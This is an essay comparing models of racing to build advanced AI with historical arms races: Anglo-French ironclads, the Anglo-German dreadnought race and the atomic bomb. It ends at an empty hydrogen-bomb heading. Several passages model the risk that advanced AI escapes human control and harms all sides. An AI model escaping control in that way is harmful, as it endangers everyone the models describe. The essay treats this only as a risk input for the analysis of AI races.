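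*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and focuses mainly on what the teams know about each other. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus a number called enmity.

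Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, meaning each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, and the maximum capability is 2. The risk of disaster then depends on what the teams know about capability. If neither team knows either capability, the risk is zero, because cutting safety adds too little to a team's chance of winning. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1/3. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

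More knowledge is dangerous here because it changes which teams cut safety. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, and it then wins only if its competitor is also weak, which is fairly rare. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind. In this example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill.

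Enmity makes the race more dangerous in all three cases. It is the difference between what a team gets from its own success and what it gets from the other's, so it combines fear and ambition in one number. A team that fears its competitor's victory and a team that wants its own would behave identically. The model can therefore predict how dangerous a race will be without any information about motive, but it can't be used to identify the motive.

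Its weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead makes the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead and on how "decisive" the race is. If one of two states has a score 0.1 higher than the other's and decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning is 52 per cent, so the outcome is almost entirely luck. The chance rises to 73 per cent when decisiveness is 10, and to above 99 per cent when it is 50.

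More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly raises the chance of victory. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in decisive races, which in the main worked example means those with a decisiveness above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead decides the race.

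Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident officials and scientists sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and secrecy and spending rose. The history fits the model, but it would fit others too, since governments with or without a rival spend more on projects that look likely to work.

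They also suggest that enmity might be high either because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would be dangerous. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. If so, American fear was mostly of Germany in particular, because a British bomb would have advanced the technology just as far.

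Disaster becomes even more likely when the loser's experiments can also go wrong. Each state's caution then prevents a smaller share of the total danger, so each has less reason to be cautious.

The weakest assumption in this model is that both states are already in the race, with fixed budgets. Most countries have never tried to build a nuclear weapon, as the three researchers acknowledge, and a model in which nobody can stay out explains little about why states enter. The model also fixes in advance what each side knows, whereas real governments spy, boast and conceal. With AI, they may not even be able to find out what a rival has. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of its capabilities are often wrong.

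Two related models focus more on the gap between leader and laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a state that is behind in a risky technology does not deploy it before catching up, as long as the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries, a bargain that can sometimes enforce itself. This would appeal to a laggard that only feared the harm of being behind, but much less to one that wanted to overtake the leader.

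### When the race is dangerous to both sides

In most arms competitions, the danger comes from the rival. Models of the race for advanced AI add a danger from the technology itself, which could escape human control and harm both the winner and the loser. How this added danger affects fear and temptation depends on a few of the models' assumptions.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Exactly one country will succeed, and AGI is worth A to the winner and B to the loser. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious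 country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the shared danger.

In this model the fear component is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the temptation component is the same amount minus c. Shared danger reduces the temptation to race against a country that is holding back, but not the fear of being left behind by a country that is racing, because in that case the danger exists whether or not the first country races too.

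Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The fear component is then 2. If c = 1, the temptation component is 1 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 3, the temptation component is −1, as in the first stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. The threshold for restraint is the fear component divided by c, so at c = 3 each country holds back if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. At c = 20 the threshold falls to 1/10. A large enough danger can therefore make restraint easy, but only for a country that thinks the other might hold back too.

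The report also has a version in which AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries gain something from ordinary AI while they wait. Restraint can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma, if a country gains more from ordinary AI when both go slowly than when it accelerates alone. With a temptation component of 1, and countries that stick to one pace throughout, the difference has to be more than 0.11 units a round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each time, and more than 1 unit if the chance is 50 per cent. Governments that think AGI is close will therefore find restraint harder, even if they are no more hostile than before.

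The result depends mostly on the assumption that one accelerating country causes all the danger. If a second accelerating country added to the danger, joining the race would also hurt the country that joined, and the fear component would shrink. In the example, an extra danger worth 2 units would eliminate it. The RAND researchers list this as a possible change to the model, along with letting countries disagree about the risk.

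Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a potential catastrophe has no effect on when players choose to deploy AGI. In the model, the first of two players to deploy takes everything if the AGI works safely, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it fails. The payoffs for going first and going second both include the expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares them.

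Suppose that deployment costs 1 unit, has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and causes a catastrophic loss of 10 if it is not. Going first beats going second once AGI is worth more than 2. But when the possible catastrophe is counted, deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the region runs from 2 to 102.

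The result is worse still if a player thinks itself more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 60 per cent and the rival's at 50, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, going first reduces its expected loss by 1. That fully offsets what the player gives up by deploying, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. It acts out of fear of its rival's carelessness, rather than fear of falling behind or a desire to lead, but to the rival it will look exactly like a competitor trying to win.

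Tan's calculation compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, so it covers the fear component but not the temptation component. Tan defends this by arguing that the race has already begun and the other side will accelerate by default. This is the weakest assumption, because it rules out the case where each side would wait if it expected the other to. If both sides might wait, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the choice looks much more like the one in the RAND model.

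*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It drops the assumption that the danger is the same whoever wins. The chance of losing control of the superintelligence depends on how careful the winner was, and is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses alone therefore makes everyone a little safer, because it might still win.

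According to the formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each does best to pause even if the other is racing. These thresholds fall when the outcome depends more on luck. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, which agrees with what Emery-Xu and colleagues found about less decisive races.

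When one state is ahead, the gap changes both states' incentives as well as their chances of winning. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy, and that losing control would be twice as bad as victory would be good. The leader then does best to pause whatever the laggard does. Given that pause, the laggard does best to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The temptation to race therefore falls on the weaker state, much as Huntington expected the weaker side to have most to gain from a new weapon.

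In this model, a state that pauses is really running a slow and careful programme. When both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence safely and wins. When only one pauses and the two are equally capable, the pausing state keeps an 18 per cent chance of coming first. A state that actually stopped would have much more to fear. Roussel and colleagues also point out that they treat nations as single rational actors, although a governing party facing an election may have shorter-term aims. The other models of AI races between states described here make the same assumption, so none of them can be used to test the domestic structure model.

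Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how governments rate the danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on those assumptions, a race would also raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, so states that want to survive should prefer joint restraint. Their argument holds if governments rate those risks as highly as they do.

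The two countries may assign different values to c. In the RAND example, suppose one country puts c at 1, the other puts it at 3, and each knows the other's view. The first is tempted to race and always accelerates. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the first will accelerate. Because the fear component is 2, it accelerates too, but only out of fear.

Two states may accept losses to obstruct each other even when both could gain from an agreement, so obstruction is also not a reliable sign of zero-sum aims. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but each does best by choosing sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes makes the competition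 worse, while a growing shared risk can create conditions for cooperation.

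## Evidence from naval competition, 1850s to 1914

Warships are useful for studying motive because they were large enough for rivals to count, took years to build, and were the subject of arguments between British ministers in letters that survive. Between the 1850s and 1914, Britain, the leading naval power, faced a challenge from France and then a larger one from Germany. Ship design was changing quickly in both periods, so either advances in technology or competition with the rival could have driven shipbuilding.

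### Britain and the French ironclads

The long era of slow change in wooden sailing ships ended between 1852 and 1870, as navies adopted steam engines, iron armour, iron hulls and heavier guns. France usually moved first. It introduced guns firing explosive shells throughout its fleet in 1837, two years before Britain adopted them, and in 1850 it launched Napoléon, the first battleship designed to rely mainly on steam.

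The British Admiralty deliberately let the French introduce new types of warship first. Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, quotes its rule as "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate". Sir Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of warship design, explained that a country with so large a navy had no interest in introducing ships that would make its own obsolete. He said Britain should wait until a foreign power forced the change, and then match it without delay. Huntington later advised leading powers to go first instead.

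In March 1858 France ordered Gloire, a wooden steamship covered in iron plates about four and a half inches thick. According to Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, the British by then had a design for a similar ship but did not want to start a race by building it. France launched Gloire in November 1859. Britain launched its reply, Warrior, in December 1860. It was nearly twice as large and had an iron hull.

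Lambert's lists of ships show that from August 1860 to February 1864 Britain never had more seagoing ironclads in service than France, and usually had fewer. At the end of 1862 France had six and Britain had four. At the end of 1864 Britain had eight and France still had six.

### Why Britain could afford to wait

British industry made the delay fairly safe. Britain produced more than four times as much pig iron as France in 1858, and its commercial shipyards could build iron ships in almost any numbers. In November 1860 France ordered ten more ironclads. When the British naval attaché in Paris confirmed this the following February, the admirals asked to build ten new ships and convert ten old ones, and warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862.

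The Duke of Somerset, the minister responsible for the navy, did not share their hurry. He wanted to see how Warrior performed at sea before ordering more iron ships, and in May and June 1861 he had the dockyards turn five unfinished wooden battleships into ironclads. The first, Royal Oak, was ready in two years. Provence, which France had ordered six months earlier, did not enter service until February 1865, partly because Napoleon III's government lost its will and cut back its programme once it saw that Britain would respond.

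A lag does little harm if a state can close it before a rival can take advantage. In the two-sided arming game, Britain's fear component was small, since holding back while its rival armed left it inferior for only a short time. Britain could have had an ironclad at about the same time as France but chose not to, which counts against any simple technological imperative that makes every state adopt a new weapon as soon as it can.

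A weaker version of the imperative still holds. The Admiralty continued to test guns against armour and to prepare designs, so it kept its technical knowledge current while putting off the expense of building ships. A country with few shipyards could not have relied on this policy, because it could not have caught up quickly.

### What Britain and France wanted

Britain measured its navy against those of specific rivals. From 1817 its two-power standard called for a fleet equal to the next two combined, usually those of France and Russia. Britain also built more slowly once the French challenge had collapsed. It ordered no ironclads in 1864 and took seven years to finish the large frigate Agincourt, begun in 1861. Both facts suggest fear of a rival more than fear of falling behind the technological frontier. However, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, resisted further savings by pointing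 to the danger from the United States, as one would expect if the programme's supporters were looking for a new justification.

Nor did Britain pay to hold France back. In January 1860, with Gloire already afloat, the two countries concluded a commercial treaty.

Britain refused a mutual limit. William Gladstone, the finance minister, and Radicals such as Richard Cobden wanted a naval agreement, and the French navy minister suggested that a British official inspect French resources. Palmerston objected that a treaty would "shackle the free action and discretion of England", and he also mentioned the navies of other powers. Lambert believes that the French were giving their British visitors false figures, so the offer of inspection may have been worth little. But Palmerston objected to the limit itself, not to the difficulty of checking it. He wanted superiority at sea so that Britain could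 act independently in Europe, not only so that it would be safe.

Napoleon III's aims were more openly competitive. In Lambert's account, he built ships that could attack British dockyards in order to frighten Britain into supporting his plans to redraw Europe's borders. He was not preparing for war, and he largely gave up this pressure when it failed.

Palmerston also exploited a fear that he only partly shared. Lambert argues that he never considered the ironclads a serious threat but encouraged talk of invasion because it helped him raise money. British spending on the army and navy together rose by about 20 per cent in 1860 and 14 per cent in 1861, before allowing for inflation. By Wallace's standard, these increases probably amounted to an arms race. Yet Britain ordered only about four ironclads a year, at a total cost of around £1 million, and they replaced wooden ships that would have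 cost at least £600,000. Most of the extra money went on fortifications and on forces outside Europe. A researcher looking only at the budgets could easily mistake spending on operations in China for spending on competition with France.

Breemer gives technology a larger role, arguing that after Gloire and Warrior, technical opportunity shaped the fleets more than strategy did, as better guns led to thicker armour and thicker armour to better guns. Armour made up about 10 per cent of Warrior's weight, but 30 per cent or more of a typical ship's by the late 1870s. Some of this contest took place entirely within Britain, where in 1862 the engineer Joseph Whitworth fired a shot through a target built like Warrior's side. Breemer's evidence is persuasive about the design of the ships but explains less about when countries built them or how many, and he himself describes the French decision to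 build Gloire as deliberate and strategic.

### Dreadnought and the technological frontier

Britain abandoned its usual caution with HMS Dreadnought, which it laid down in October 1905 and completed in December 1906. Most earlier battleships carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, and Herwig, in *New Course*, notes that it was the first major warship with turbine engines. Navies expected to fight at longer range, partly to stay clear of torpedoes. At that range gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, and could not easily tell the splashes of different-sized guns apart.

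Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, points out that Dreadnought made all earlier battleships obsolete, and with them Britain's existing lead. Walker had wanted to avoid exactly this. Building Dreadnought makes more sense if other countries were about to build such a ship anyway, and several were. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, quotes the naval historian David Brown's verdict that it was "a ship whose time had come". Vittorio Cuniberti, an Italian naval designer, published a plan in 1903 for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. The US Congress authorised two ships with eight each in March 1905. Japan had designed Satsuma to carry twelve, and laid it down five months before Britain began Dreadnought.

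Designers in Italy, the United States and Japan reached similar answers to the same problems of range and gunnery, although their countries had different enemies and nobody had yet built an all-big-gun battleship for them to respond to. This is the best evidence for the technological imperative in these two naval competitions.

The technological frontier led every navy to much the same idea, but not all of them hurried to build. The first of the American ships entered service only in 1910. Japan completed Satsuma with a mix of 12-inch and 10-inch guns because the larger ones were scarce and expensive.

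Historians disagree about why Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy from 1904, wanted Dreadnought. Arthur Marder, who wrote the standard account in the 1960s, believed that Fisher was preparing to face Germany. Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that the main pressure was financial, because Britain could no longer afford up-to-date ships in the numbers and varieties it needed. Ross thinks that Fisher did not want a new generation of battleships at all. In Ross's view, Fisher planned to defend home waters with submarines and protect the empire with fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers, and he built Dreadnought to demonstrate the technology. The 1905 naval budget fits Ross's argument, since it provided for one battleship and four large cruisers, though the Admiralty later dropped one of the cruisers.

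In *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, Seligmann (2016) rejects the claim that Germany hardly troubled the Admiralty. He points out that Japan had destroyed the Russian navy by 1905, and that Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914. But Britain ordered 24 of the 32 in 1909 or later, so those orders are better evidence of policy after the German build-up than of Fisher's thinking in 1904.

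Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, gives a chronology consistent with much of both views. He writes that British policy responded mainly to France, Russia, tight budgets and new technology until well after 1906, and that Germany became a primary concern by 1908. If he is right, new technology and tight budgets shaped the design of Dreadnought more than Germany did, while Germany was the main reason Britain built so many successors.

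### Tirpitz's fleet

German motives are less disputed. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, and navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to a huge expansion. According to his "risk" theory, Britain would not dare attack a fleet that could damage the Royal Navy badly enough to leave it exposed to other powers. He also hoped the fleet would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Seligmann notes that in secret internal documents, where they had no public to impress, German officials stated their intention to challenge Britain.

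Tirpitz chose a fleet of 60 battleships because he calculated that it would force Britain to maintain at least 90, which he thought it could neither pay for nor man. Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had destroyed the Danish fleet at Copenhagen. They had this fear partly because Germany had decided to build a fleet that Britain might want to destroy.

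The German navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the 1908 law raised the rate to four for the next four years. The table shows the number of dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in each year's budget, excluding ships paid for by British colonies or foreign governments.

| Budget year | British ships | German ships | British total | German total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
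| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 17 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 21 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 39 | 26 |

Bönker also gives 26 for Germany in 1914, counting ships in service and under construction. His British figure is 45. The difference between the British figures matches three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for and three that Britain took over in 1914 from Turkish and Chilean orders.

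Germany mostly ordered ships on the timetable set by its navy laws, whatever Britain did. Britain ordered fewer ships while a Liberal government was trying to save money, then quadrupled its orders in a single year.

### The 1909 scare

The jump to eight ships followed an intelligence report. In the autumn of 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin learned that Germany had promised contracts for two ships about six months early, and that shipyards were already collecting materials. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how the Admiralty checked the report through Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms manufacturer Vickers. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, Dawson walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship had begun.

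The British had assumed that Germany would have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty now expected Germany to have 17, and possibly 21, while Britain would have 18. The public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually agreed to build eight. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

The alarm proved false, as with the later missile gap, but the reports behind it were largely accurate. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that Germany had promised the contracts early. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that the ships would also be finished early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because one industrial group made almost all the armour and often delivered it late.

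The early start seems to have had a domestic purpose. Tirpitz said that he had wanted a better price and that one shipyard was trying to avoid laying off workers. Philip Dumas, who had just left his post as attaché in Berlin, later recalled telling the Admiralty in August 1908 that the ships would provide work during a slump. In London, however, the early start looked like an attempt to overtake the Royal Navy.

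Seligmann makes a good case that the Admiralty's leaders sincerely believed in the danger, which some historians have suspected them of inventing to get a larger budget. Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, had taken office as an opponent of high defence spending, and he risked his career by demanding eight ships. An admiral on the Board gave the same estimates of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague.

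Commercial interests may still have influenced what the Admiralty heard. It distrusted H. H. Mulliner, the manager of an ordnance company, because he stood to profit from new orders. It trusted Dawson because of his naval background, although Vickers stood to profit too.

The news was alarming because the Admiralty believed it had lost the advantage that had let Somerset wait in 1861. Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, called it a "false assumption" that Britain could still build faster than Germany. This fear of falling behind depended on an overestimate of German building speed. Slade calculated that Germany might start its ships about 14 months before Britain started its own for the same year. If both countries took two years to build a battleship, Britain's ships would be ready 14 months after Germany's, but Germany actually took closer to three years, which would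 reduce the gap to two months.

### The failure to agree on a limit

Britain and Germany discussed a naval agreement several times. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Britain would have cancelled four of the eight ships of 1909 if Germany had agreed to negotiate an end to the race. Britain wanted 60 per cent more capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) than Germany, but Tirpitz would accept only a ratio of four to three. For every 15 German ships, Britain would have had 24 under its own proposal and 20 under his.

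Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to try again for an agreement. Germany was preparing another navy law and wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war, which Britain would not do. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage. Successive German chancellors and most civilian officials concerned with foreign policy wanted better relations with Britain, but Tirpitz blocked any compromise. In both countries, shipbuilders, newspapers and navy leagues made it harder for politicians to make concessions. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, also stresses that the two countries' aims conflicted, since British leaders wanted to remove the German naval threat and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet.

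Britain and Germany could both have gained from limiting spending. A British fleet of 24 ships and a German fleet of 15 would have had the same ratio as 48 and 30, for about half the money. But the two countries were also bargaining over the ratio, and that part of the negotiation was zero-sum.

Britain's insistence on superiority could still have come from fear. The country depended on imported food, and its leaders thought that losing control of the sea could mean starvation or invasion. Equality with Germany at sea would not have made the two countries equally safe, because Germany had a much larger army. Fear explains Tirpitz's position less well. Germany could have accepted a smaller fleet without exposing itself to conquest, but it would have lost its means of pressuring Britain.

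Neither Britain nor Germany made much effort to hold back the other's industry. Krupp, the German arms manufacturer, let British officers tour its works at Essen. In January 1908 British naval intelligence heard that Krupp had ordered a 4,000-ton forging press from a firm in Sheffield, and Seligmann mentions no attempt to stop the sale. This is some evidence against all-out zero-sum rivalry, though it may only show that governments before 1914 seldom interfered with such trade.

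### Whether quality followed the frontier and numbers followed the rival

The spread of new types of ship fits the technological imperative fairly well, because countries with quite different enemies adopted steam, armour and the all-big-gun battleship. The number of ships a country ordered depended much more on its particular rivals, in South America as well as in Europe. From 1907 Brazil, Argentina and Chile ordered dreadnoughts, the latest type, from foreign shipyards, and decided how many they needed by looking at one another. Brazil ordered three and sold one before it was finished, and Argentina and Chile ordered two each.

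Rivals also affected the quality of each other's ships. Britain had a design for an ironclad by March 1858 but did not order one until France had begun building its own. Fifty years later, Britain improved its ships partly to make the naval race harder for Germany to afford. Seligmann argues that Tirpitz wanted to compete only in numbers, and that Britain responded by also making each ship larger, faster and more expensive. British guns grew from 12 inches in Dreadnought to 13.5 inches in some of the ships of 1909, when the newest German dreadnoughts had 12-inch guns, and to 15 inches in the ships of 1912.

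Designers of the most advanced battleships also had more than one good option, so a navy could be ahead in armour and behind in firepower. Herwig notes that Hans Bürkner, the chief German designer, gave protection priority over guns and made the main armour belt as thick as the calibre of the heavy guns.

Britain would probably have replaced its old battleships with dreadnoughts eventually, even without a German challenge. But it would have had little reason to order eight in 1909 after ordering two the year before, because British estimates of the German fleet had changed much more over that year than the technology had.

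## Evidence from nuclear weapons and missiles

American officials misjudged German and Soviet weapons between 1939 and 1972 by much more than the British Admiralty overestimated the German fleet in 1909. Their mistakes are useful for studying motive, because a government that learns its rival is behind has to decide whether to slow down. The United States faced that choice over the atomic bomb, the missile build-up of the early 1960s and missiles with several warheads. The hydrogen bomb differs because the Soviet programme that Americans feared was real.

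### The atomic bomb and the fear of Germany

The American atomic programme grew out of a warning about Germany. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) raised the possibility of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" made from uranium. He ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that an institute in Berlin was repeating some of the American research.

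*When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of American scientists' fear of a German bomb to mid-1942, when the United States moved from research to production under the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that June that German bombs might fall on America in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew whatever American physicists knew. The warning also helped him get more resources for his own work, though Wellerstein thinks his fear was genuine.

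At about the same time, the Germans were making the opposite decision. They judged that a bomb would take an immense effort beyond their means, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. *Bomb Apologetics* recounts that the news of Hiroshima in August 1945 astounded ten German physicists whom the British had interned, because they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. This fits the idea that fear of falling behind drives arms races, since the Allies thought they might be behind and raced to build a bomb, while the Germans did not. However, Germany's shortage of resources would also explain its choice.

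The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while any doubt remained. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he described the race in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize documents and question scientists, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

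### Why the project continued

The news from Europe did not slow the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944, the only scientist there to do so. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls asking others why they stayed. They most often said they were curious to see whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared damaging their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

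The government had its own reasons to go on, most obviously the war with Japan. This makes the atomic bomb an imperfect test of whether states slow down when a rival proves to be behind. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the Target?*, found that a high-level committee was already discussing Japanese targets in May 1943, when fear of a German bomb was strong. The committee preferred a Japanese target because the Germans would have been more likely to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Fear of Germany therefore influenced the choice of target, so the choice is not evidence that Germany had never been the real reason for the project.

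Makhijani puts more weight on momentum. The project had taken scarce labour and materials from the rest of the war effort, and members of Congress wanted to know what it was for. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded, nobody would investigate it, and if it failed, nobody would investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed. These officials had a strong domestic reason to produce a working bomb, regardless of what Germany was doing.

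There is also evidence of rivalry with the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. A forty-year-old memory of a dinner conversation would be weak evidence on its own, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. He acted on this view by trying to buy up the world's supply of uranium ore. In March 1945 he also had American bombers destroy a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, before Soviet troops could capture it. Few episodes in these four cases come as close to zero-sum rivalry, because the United States was spending money and risking aircrews to hold back a country that was far behind.

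Groves did not speak for the whole government, but others also had the Soviet Union in mind. Byun and Carson (2025), in *Performative Violence and the Spectacular Debut of the Atomic Bomb*, argue that American leaders planned the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki partly to change how other countries saw American power, so that Washington could shape the post-war order. This would better explain how the United States used the bomb than why it built it. Fear of one specific rival best explains why the project began. Once that fear was gone, the war with Japan, the money already spent and the coming contest with Moscow were each probably enough to keep the project going.

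### The failed plans of 1946

After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a mutual limit. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, endorsed a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done much to design. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the plan's designers wanted the authority to spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be far behind if the agreement collapsed. This would have reduced the fear component in the two-sided arming game.

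President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it in ways that gave the Soviet Union more to fear. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council member able to veto it. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have stopped the process once it had the survey results.

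Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy those they had within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. Only the United States had any to destroy, so it would have taken the first risk under this plan, as the Soviet Union would have under the American one.

Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history. In the vote on 31 December, ten countries voted in favour and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan had effectively failed.

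Stalin had reason to fear a plan that would keep him behind, and according to a Carnegie Endowment (2005) account of the talks, he was not going to accept one that might have preserved the American advantage even briefly. But a Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Like Palmerston in the 1860s, Sobolev was objecting to the limit itself, and a better inspection scheme would not have satisfied him. The Americans had sent most of their troops home and refused to give up the bomb without reliable controls.

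Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The talks are therefore a poor test of whether either government would have accepted a limit it could verify, since neither was offered one that protected it at every stage.

American production of atomic bombs looks much more like a response to fear of a rival than an attempt to build the largest possible lead. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed that the United States had 196 bombs, when it had about seven. It still had fewer than 20 in 1947. Technical problems slowed the work, but American officials also generally believed that a Soviet bomb was many years away. A government determined to extend its lead would still have had reason to hurry. Production rose enormously after the first Soviet test, and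 by 1959 the two countries' arsenals had passed 10,000 weapons.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall offers a broader explanation for the failure of control, arguing that governments acquired nuclear weapons before they agreed on how dangerous the weapons were. In his summary of the article, he describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control and says Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, societies had adapted to the weapons in ways that made them hard to give up. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer. People alive today benefit from this, while future generations bear much of the risk that deterrence will eventually fail.

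Rendall's argument resembles the RAND example in which two countries rate a shared danger differently and both end up racing. It also means that countries can keep weapons after their original reason for building them is gone. A government that believes nuclear deterrence keeps the peace has a reason to keep its bombs even if it doesn't fear new technology or want to dominate anyone.

### The hydrogen bomb

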